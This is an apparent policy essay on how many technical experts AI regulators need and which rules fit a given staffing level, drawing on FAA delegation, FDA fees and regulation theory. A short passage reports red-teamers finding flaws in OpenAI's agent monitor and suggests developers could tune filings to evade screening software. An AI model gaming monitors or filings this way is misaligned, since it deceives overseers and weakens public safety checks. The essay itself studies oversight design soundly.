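Companies are relying on a handful of small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, most of them nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If ten developers each used a team of six, they would need 60 experienced evaluators, about three times the number of technical staff in the AI Office's safety unit. The AI Office, the British institute and CAISI are trying to hire from the same small pool of people. An audit duty could therefore make a regulator's own recruitment harder, since audit firms can pass the cost of high salaries on to their clients and a government can't.

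Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce argued against the auditor register, telling the California Senate Appropriations Committee that the state was acting before standards or qualified auditors existed. They have an interest in avoiding audits, but the evidence supports them on this point. The state's accountancy board, which would have to share the supervision, also expected inconsistent audits and widely varying costs.

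Accounting firms could take on some of the checking quite quickly. They already know how to check whether a company follows its written procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires. California also lets licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence rules instead of the new ones. But most accountants can't judge an AI evaluation, so the supply of auditors would grow fastest for the checks that a regulator's administrators could have done anyway.

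### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

According to The Decoder, Amodei called in June 2026 for a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory testing of AI models by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block dangerous ones. The FAA leaves much of its checking to the companies it regulates. It authorises employees of an aircraft maker to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The company pays and manages these employees, but they are supposed to make these decisions as the FAA would.

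While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them, or one official for every 33 employees. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself.

He was testifying because two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and important FAA officials did not know about the change.

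The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an inquiry by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on some of the employees acting for the FAA. The Department of Transportation's inspector general (2020) found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

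In its final report of September 2020, a House of Representatives committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. He judged the result catastrophic. Several employees with delegated FAA authority knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they saw potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

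Some inquiries blamed delegation, but an expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was sound overall and should be improved, not abandoned. Air travel became extremely safe while the FAA delegated much of its work, and the agency's own engineers could not have known every aircraft as well as Boeing's did.

More overseers would have helped only partly. An official can't ask about a design change that nobody has mentioned, although one with time to follow the flight tests might have noticed it. Congress mainly tried to protect the delegated employees. A December 2020 law gave the FAA a say in who gets the role and made it an offence for managers to interfere with these employees. This added to the agency's work, because it now has to vet individuals and investigate complaints of pressure as well as approve aircraft.

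An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate checking to a developer's employees, who have the expertise and access it lacks. Illinois gives employees a more limited role. Its law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. This requires little from the state until a report arrives, when it needs someone who can tell a real danger from a misunderstanding.

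Using developers' own staff as checkers also depends on their being willing to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An employee with power to approve a model for the government would be under much more pressure, since a refusal could hold up a product worth billions.

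### What software can read

Financial supervisors already use AI to review documents. The ECB has a tool that reads the questionnaires banks submit about proposed directors and flags answers that need attention. Other ECB tools search supervisory documents and help inspectors word their findings consistently. These tools save staff a lot of reading, but people still make the decisions.

Published error rates are rare. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, produced one of the few in early 2024, when it had a language model and its own staff summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI was involved gave the human summaries 81 per cent of the available marks and the model's 47 per cent. The model often missed nuance and context, and some assessors thought its summaries would create extra work. ASIC used Llama 2, a model from 2023, so its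 score is almost no guide to what current models can do. But the method is cheap, and an AI regulator could repeat it with model reports in a few weeks.

No AI regulator appears to have published such a trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff a newer tool, an AI assistant called Elsa, in June 2025, and within weeks employees told CNN that it had cited studies that did not exist. Reviewers may not save any time if they have to look up every reference.

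An AI regulator would probably find software most useful for reading test records. In the invented example of 40 simulated break-ins, a model could read all the records in minutes and pick out the runs that might have failed because of a crash or a refusal. It could also compare each six-monthly report with the one before, or check a developer's stated training compute against its chip records.

Even moderately accurate software could spare officials most of the reading. Suppose a report makes 200 checkable claims, four of them wrong. Software that catches three-quarters of the errors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound claims would produce about 13 flags, three of them real errors. The official would check 13 claims instead of 200 but miss the fourth error. That may be acceptable if nobody would otherwise read the report, but not if the missed error concerns whether the model can help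 someone build a weapon. Software will also tend to miss omissions that only a specialist would notice.

A developer also has a strong incentive to find out what the software misses. According to METR, in October one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If two outsiders can do that in three weeks, a developer could probably learn to write filings that a regulator's software would not flag.

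The best models for this work come from the companies the regulator supervises. If the AI Office used Claude to read OpenAI's filings, it would be putting OpenAI's secrets into a rival's product, and would need firm guarantees about where the data went. If it used Claude to read Anthropic's filings, the model might judge them too leniently. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tended to give higher marks to text they had written. Developers now use their own models for much of their writing, so this bias could affect a large part of what the regulator receives. A regulator that depends on a company's model may also hesitate to order that model off the market.

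The regulator can reduce these risks by running an openly available model on its own computers and having a second model from a different developer read the same filing. It can also occasionally plant known errors in old filings and count how many the software finds, much as the researchers in Gujarat repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements. This takes a few good engineers, but a regulator needs hardly any more of them as the number of filings grows.

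### Charging the industry for more staff

The FDA dealt with its shortage of reviewers more directly, by hiring more of them. In the 1980s it had so few that new drugs often waited more than two years for a decision. Under a 1992 law, drug companies began to pay a fee with each application (now more than $4 million for most new drugs), and the agency spent the money on staff. The staff reviewing drugs grew from about 1,300 to well over 2,000 in a decade. GAO reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

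Illinois already requires large AI developers to share the cost of administering its AI law, as estimated by the state agency, including any shortfall from earlier years. These developers could easily afford a well-staffed regulator. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year per expert, 100 experts would cost $35 million, or $7 million each if five developers split the bill. That is 1.4 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a negligible share for OpenAI.

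Fees don't fix rigid pay scales, slow recruitment or nationality rules, which have held back the AI Office at least as much as its budget has. Congress had to give the FDA separate authority in 2016 to pay scientists more than normal government rates.

Fees can also come with conditions. Drug companies pay fees to the FDA, and in return the agency works to deadlines. It now aims to decide on 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of priority ones within six. For most new drugs, these periods start at the end of a 60-day initial check. Congress renews the fee law every five years, after the agency has negotiated its targets with the industry.

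Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline. Compared with drugs approved at other times, these had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a serious new safety warning. The first figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27.8.

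FDA officials replied in the same journal that the researchers had misclassified some of the drugs, and that the agency's own data showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected their data and said the association remained. In 2012 Carpenter and a different group of co-authors published another study that again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. The pattern is probably real, though the original figures may well overstate it. The pattern doesn't prove that haste caused the harm, because reviewers may take longest over the drugs that are hardest to judge.

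Deadlines would put less pressure on reviewers in the EU, where a late review doesn't delay a model's release. In a licensing system like the one Amodei proposes, a deadline would put reviewers in the FDA's position, under pressure from an impatient company to decide before they finish testing. The FDA can extend its deadline by three months if a company submits a major amendment late in the review. An AI law could similarly pause the review period while the regulator reruns a test or waits for access to the model.

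## Choosing a design for a given number of staff

A government that knows roughly how many experts it can hire can work out which rules they could enforce. Economists and lawyers who study regulation have written a lot that can help. They disagree mainly about whether a regulator with few experts should commit to a simple rule early or keep its options open while it learns.

### When a rule repays the work of writing it

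Kaplow's point that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply leads to a simple calculation of when a rule saves work overall:

Break-even number of decisions = extra hours to write the rule ÷ hours saved per decision

Suppose a law requires "adequate" testing, and officials need 600 hours to judge each filing, as in the earlier estimate. The regulator could write a detailed rule that specifies which tests developers must run, which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and what score counts as dangerous. Suppose this rule takes 16,000 more hours to write than the "adequate" standard, but officials can check a filing against it in 50 hours. At 550 hours saved per filing, the rule would make up for the extra writing time after about 29 decisions.

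With 60 filings a year, the regulator reaches that point in just under six months. This is surprisingly quick for an industry with so few companies, and it happens because each case takes so long that a few dozen are enough.

The result depends heavily on how long the rule lasts before experts have to write it again.

| Life of the rule | Filings it covers | Reviewing hours saved | Hours saved after the cost of writing |
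|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 | 8,250 | −7,750 |
| 6 months | 30 | 16,500 | 500 |
| 1 year | 60 | 33,000 | 17,000 |
| 2 years | 120 | 66,000 | 50,000 |

A rule that lasts a year saves the work of about 14 reviewers. One that lasts six months saves almost nothing, and since the inputs are guesses, it could easily take more work than it saves. But a revision might take much less work than the first version. If each rewrite took 5,000 hours, even a rule that experts revised every six months would save 11,500 hours in each six-month period after the first. The number of developers matters too. With five developers and 25 filings a year, the original rule would need to last 14 months to break even.

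The formula treats all hours as equal, which makes the detailed rule look better than it is. People who have run evaluations must do most of the writing, and a regulator may have very few of them. If it had five, each with 1,200 hours a year, they would need two years and eight months to write the rule, even if they did nothing else. The rule would probably be out of date by then. The regulator with the most to gain from a detailed rule may therefore have to copy one from another country or borrow people to write it.

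A crude limit takes much less time to write. If experts need 2,000 hours to choose the limit and officials need five hours to apply it to each filing, four filings are enough to recover the time spent choosing it. But the formula includes only hours, and a crude limit leads to more wrong decisions.

Kaplow also argues that firms can learn what a rule requires more easily than what a standard requires, so their conduct is more likely to reflect the rule. A developer that has to guess what "adequate" means may well guess in its own favour, especially if it doubts that anyone will read the filing closely.

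### Why a weak enforcer may do better with a limit

Economists generally prefer to tax a harmful activity, because firms that gain a lot from it can pay the tax and carry on. Governments often ban or cap it instead. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that they do so because bans and caps are cheaper to enforce. If a state bans Sunday alcohol sales, an inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any passer-by can report a violation. If the state taxes Sunday sales more heavily, the inspector has to go through the accounts to check whether the shop recorded Sunday sales as Saturday ones.

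In the model, an official pursues a case only if winning it is worth more to the official than it costs. Spotting a breach of a limit is free, but proving it in court is not. Proving that a firm hasn't paid a tax costs just as much, and finding the unpaid tax costs extra. An invented example shows how this affects the choice. Half the firms in an industry gain 10 from an activity, the other half gain 2, and each firm that continues the activity causes 7 in harm.

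| Policy | Firms that carry on | Average net benefit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| No rule that anyone enforces | All | −1 |
| Limit that closes the industry | None | 0 |
| Tax of 7 that officials enforce | Those that gain 10 | 1.5 |

The tax gives the best result if officials enforce it. But suppose a successful case is worth 10 to an official, proof costs 4 and finding an unpaid tax costs another 8. Officials won't spend 12 to gain 10, so they don't enforce the tax and every firm carries on. A limit costs only 4 to enforce, so officials enforce it. The limit shuts down useful firms along with harmful ones, but the result is still better than −1. If proof alone cost more than 10, neither policy would work, and the government could only leave the industry alone.

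Like the tax, a duty of adequate safeguards should let safe AI models through and stop dangerous ones, but only if someone does the expensive checking. A blunt limit on AI developers might be the better choice for a regulator that can't do the checking, though this depends on two of the model's assumptions.

A simple rule is easier to enforce when outsiders can easily see a breach. Anyone can notice that a developer has released a model without publishing its safety framework, and rivals and journalists have reasons to look. But nobody outside the company can see how much compute it used, so a compute cap loses much of the advantage that Glaeser and Shleifer describe.

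The other is that the industry does more harm than good when nobody regulates it. If each firm did 5 units of harm instead of 7, leaving them all alone would give an average benefit of 1, and closing the industry would still give 0. The weak enforcer should then do nothing. Two people who agree about a regulator's staffing can therefore disagree about a blunt limit if only one of them thinks the models it would stop are mostly dangerous.

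Glaeser and Shleifer accept that firms look for ways around crude limits. When Mexico limited its banks' borrowing abroad, the banks did much the same thing through elaborate swap contracts. But Glaeser and Shleifer don't think this favours the more refined policy, which can be even worse where enforcement is poor.

### Requiring developers to plan

Regulators can also make firms work out their own precautions. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares this approach with two more familiar ones. A regulator can specify the technology firms must use, which works when firms are alike and change slowly. If it can measure results easily, it can set a required result, such as a maximum level of emissions. When firms differ and results are hard to measure, there is a strong case for requiring each firm to analyse its own risks and plan for them.

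Frontier AI fits this description well because developers' methods differ and change quickly, and nobody can measure a small chance of a catastrophe. Safety frameworks are an example of the approach.

A planning duty still leaves the regulator with a lot of expert work. Officials often need to see how the firm made its plan, judge whether the plan follows from the data, and check that the firm carries it out. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 GAO report on American meat plants, which have to plan how to prevent contamination. The government had inspectors in every plant, but they typically knew too little about microbes and plan evaluation to judge the plans.

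The more closely a firm's interests match the public's, the less officials need to check. Massachusetts requires factories to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but doesn't make them act on what they find. In one survey, about 80 per cent of factories had still carried out at least some of the projects they identified. With a duty like this, officials may only have to check that the firm made a serious effort, for instance by hiring trained people and studying the hazards.

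Protecting a model from theft is partly like this, since theft also hurts the developer. But if a customer used a model to build a weapon, most of the harm would fall on other people, so the regulator has to check both the developer's plan for preventing this and whether the developer follows it. Coglianese and Lazer think this is the most common situation.

A duty to act on a plan can discourage firms from planning properly. Suppose a firm has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a change that would save it $1 million, and a 10 per cent chance of discovering a problem that the regulator would make it spend $2 million to fix. On average it loses $100,000 by looking, so it would rather not look. A developer that must delay a model whenever it finds a dangerous ability has a similar reason to test lightly. The regulator then needs staff who can tell whether the developer tested thoroughly enough,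 and those are the staff it has most trouble hiring.

### Principles first, or supervision

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, but they consider safety practices one at a time and suggest a different level of detail for each.

| Duty | Suggested detail | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report information to the government | Quite specific | Officials know fairly well what to ask for, and companies have reasons to hold it back |
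| Let outsiders report ordinary software flaws | Relatively specific | Established programmes offer a model |
| Protect models from theft | In between | National-security experts know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are less well understood |
| Test models for dangerous abilities | General | Methods are new, and the best way to bring out abilities differs between models |
| Match safeguards to a model's abilities | General | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |

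Most of the duties they would specify in detail are ones that administrators could help check. They would keep the others general because a developer's own employees know best how to get the most out of its models, and a regulator that prescribed tests now might choose the wrong ones. In terms of the break-even calculation, they doubt that a regulator could write a good testing rule, and even a good one might not last six months.

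The drawback is that the general duties are the ones that need scarce engineers. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles cost more to enforce, so they also ask for close oversight and more capacity. They expect the rules to become more specific over time.

Wills puts even more weight on learning. His supervisors would start by gathering information and spreading good safety practices from one developer to another, while the government held off on rigid rules. If serious risks appeared, the supervisors could quickly do more. They could also find out about models that a developer uses internally but hasn't released, which a rule about releases would miss. Companies that were open with them could expect lighter oversight, which would give those companies some reason to volunteer information.

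Wills acknowledges that wide discretion can lead to arbitrary decisions, and that supervisors may become too deferential to companies that pay much more than the government does. These risks are especially high in a small office. If only two officials understand a developer's tests, hardly anyone else can question their judgement, and the developer might hire one of them.

The argument for blunt limits is that both proposals assume close oversight, which a short-staffed regulator can't provide. If the regulator never hires the experts, developers decide for themselves what "adequate" means. A blunt limit still applies when half the posts are vacant. Schuett and colleagues could fairly reply that they also asked for the experts, and that a government that ignores half of their advice hasn't tried their proposal.

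The disagreement is largely about how quickly governments can hire. The AI Office took about two years to reach the size the Commission had announced for its first day, which suggests that a law should include some duties that work while the regulator has unfilled posts. Not every duty has to be a simple rule, though, and a regulator that is still hiring can supervise one or two developers closely.

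### Five, 40 and 150 experts

Reversing the earlier staffing estimates shows what a fixed number of technical staff could do. Suppose again that developers send 60 filings a year, that reading one takes 600 hours, and that rerunning its main tests takes another 1,400. Each expert has 1,200 hours a year, and the regulator keeps a fifth of that time free to prevent a backlog.

| Technical staff | Usable hours a year | Filings they could read if they reran no tests | Filings they could read and rerun tests for |
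|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,800 | 8 | 2 |
| 40 | 38,400 | All 60 | 19 |
| 150 | 144,000 | All 60 | All 60, with 24,000 hours to spare |

The regulator with five experts would have to leave most questions of adequacy unexamined. Five people can't cover biosecurity, cyberattacks, evaluation methods, statistics and information security in any depth, so even its eight reviews would have gaps. Administrators could check publication, audit certificates and deadlines, while the experts dealt with serious incidents and doubtful compute figures. This work would leave the experts less time for the eight reviews.

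The regulator could choose filings at random for the remaining reviews to deter developers from skimping on tests. Each filing would have a 13 per cent chance of being reviewed, and a developer that sent five a year would have about an even chance of at least one review. Coglianese and Lazer note that a regulator can make up for a low chance of detection with a heavier penalty. If a developer saves €1 million by skimping on tests, a 13 per cent chance of discovery deters it only if the fine is above about €7.5 million. If the reviewers catch the problem only half the time, the fine has to be twice that. The EU's maximum fines are high enough, but a fine does little good after a catastrophe. The regulator would therefore want to use most of its reviews on the models that worry it most and choose only a few at random.

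With 40 experts, the regulator could read every filing but would rerun hardly any tests. It would probably do better to have the experts read 40 filings and rerun the tests for ten of them, which takes 38,000 hours, and give the other 20 filings to administrators. Those 20 could be updates that report few changes. The regulator could also save time by checking slow-changing arrangements less often. Coglianese and Lazer observe that an occasional visit is enough to check whether a food plant has installed refrigeration, but not whether its workers keep the surfaces clean. Similarly, officials could check once a year that a developer stores its models on secure machines, and look more often at how its staff respond to signs of misuse.

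The AI Office's safety unit falls between these two regulators. If it has about 20 technical staff, they could read 32 of the 60 filings if they reran no tests. The unit therefore needs a way, written or unwritten, to decide which filings it will not read closely.

A regulator with 150 experts could judge adequacy case by case and check the developers' results for itself, with the equivalent of 25 people left for incidents, new tests and revising its thresholds. This staffing would not be generous compared with bank supervision. In 2014 the Federal Reserve alone assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies, and matching that for ten AI developers would take 150 to 200 people. Even a regulator of this size should keep some blunt rules, since it gains nothing by having an engineer decide whether a developer has published a document.

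### What happens to a model nobody has reviewed

A law also has to determine whether a developer may release a model before the regulator has reviewed its filing. Suppose developers finish 24 new models a year and the regulator can review 16. If developers may release without a review, eight models a year go on sale unexamined, and the duty to have adequate safeguards has little effect on those eight. If they must wait, eight models are waiting at the end of the first year, 16 after the second and 24 after the third. A developer that joined the queue then would wait 18 months.

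Canada required fish processors to get their safety plans approved in advance, while the American FDA checked the plans afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to funding, describing the FDA as "resource-starved" and its Canadian counterpart as better funded.

They think regulators have more reason to get involved early when it is hard to say in advance what a good plan looks like, or when firms might write plans only to satisfy the requirement. Both are true of AI. But regulators that approve plans in advance still have to inspect firms later, so approval can add to their total work. The regulators with the best reasons to require approval may therefore have too few staff to do it.

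The default also affects what developers want from the regulator. A developer that can release its model without waiting for the review loses little by sending a long, confusing filing, and may be happy for the review to take a year. If it has to wait, it wants a clear filing and plenty of reviewers. It may even agree to help pay for the reviewers, as American drug companies do, though it may also press them to decide too quickly.

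Holding back a release doesn't stop a developer from using the model internally. If the main danger is that the model escapes or someone steals it, a long queue protects the public less than it seems to.

A small regulator could use a short waiting period instead. Suppose each developer has to wait 30 days after filing, and an expert spends 40 hours on a first look. For 24 models this takes 960 hours a year. The regulator with five experts would have 3,840 hours left, enough to hold back six models for full review and let the rest go ahead. A 40-hour look would miss a lot, including most faults hidden in the test records, but it would give the regulator a chance to stop a model with an obvious problem before anyone could buy it.

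### Whether simple rules keep a regulator small

One objection to blunt rules is that they remove a government's reason to build capacity that it could build if it tried. A finance minister who hears that a few administrators can enforce the law is unlikely to pay for 100 engineers. Several years later, everyone may agree that the rule is too crude, but the regulator won't have anyone who can run a better one.

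Recent experience gives this objection mixed support. Britain built Europe's largest team of testers with no law to enforce, so a government can want experts for reasons other than enforcement. The EU passed a demanding law and still struggled to recruit, so detailed duties don't reliably bring in the staff to enforce them. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and a legislature that had chosen simpler duties might have given the AI Office even fewer posts.

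The wording of a limit can reduce the problem. A law could forbid developers from releasing models trained with more than a certain amount of compute unless the regulator has reviewed them. Developers of models above that limit would then have to wait for a reviewer, which would give them a reason to support a bigger budget for the regulator or pay fees towards one. They would want fast reviewers more than strict ones, so the regulator would still need to control who it hired and decide when a review was complete.

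The legislature could also set the limit to expire after, say, three years, so that it would have to reconsider whether the regulator was ready for something better. But if the staff hadn't arrived by then and the legislature couldn't agree on an extension, the limit would lapse anyway.

### Harmless models stopped and dangerous ones missed

A compute limit will stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, such as a small model that learned from a much larger one. These errors are serious, but the limit should be compared with the reviews the regulator could actually carry out.

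Suppose four of the year's 24 models are dangerous, and eight models exceed the limit, including three of the dangerous ones. The regulator has five experts, who can do eight full reviews. For simplicity, assume the reviewers never make a mistake.

| Design | Dangerous models stopped, out of 4 | Harmless models stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit with no reviews | 3 | 5 |
| Eight random reviews, other models released | 1.3 on average | 0 |
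| Eight random reviews, other models held back | 4 | 13.3 on average |
| Limit, with a review for each model above it | 3 | 0 |

On these figures, the regulator does best by combining the threshold with reviews. It reviews the models above the threshold and allows those it finds harmless. Each of these models is banned by default until its review is finished. The regulator can also control its workload, because a higher threshold means fewer reviews.

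The combined design works only if the compute limit is a reasonable guide to danger. If compute were unrelated to danger, the eight models above the limit would include 1.3 dangerous ones on average, the same as a random choice of eight. Eight reviews would also take all the experts' usable time, leaving none for incidents or models below the limit. If twelve developers applied for exemptions instead of eight, the regulator would have a queue again.

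Holding back every model the regulator hasn't reviewed stops 13 harmless models a year. Someone who regards a single missed model as a potential disaster might still prefer this, while someone who expects great benefits from those 13 would find it absurd. More staff would make the choice easier, because each extra review reduces the number of harmless models held back.

### Keeping the limit up to date

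Staff who never review filings will struggle to tell when a limit no longer works. This is perhaps the best argument for supervision, because officials learn what current models can do by examining them. An office that only checked compute figures against the limit might keep enforcing it for years after developers had found ways to get the same abilities with a tenth of the compute.

A few random reviews of models below the limit would help, but a small regulator would learn slowly from them. If eight randomly chosen models were all found harmless, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of dangerous ones would still be about 31 per cent. Lowering that bound to 5 per cent would take about 60 reviews, all with the same result. At eight a year, this would take more than seven years, and the early results would be out of date long before then.

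The regulator with five experts would therefore have to rely heavily on the findings of others, such as Britain's institute, auditors and outside evaluators. But officials who have never run a test will find it hard to tell which findings to trust. The regulator should probably carry out two or three full reviews a year for practice, even if its law never requires one.
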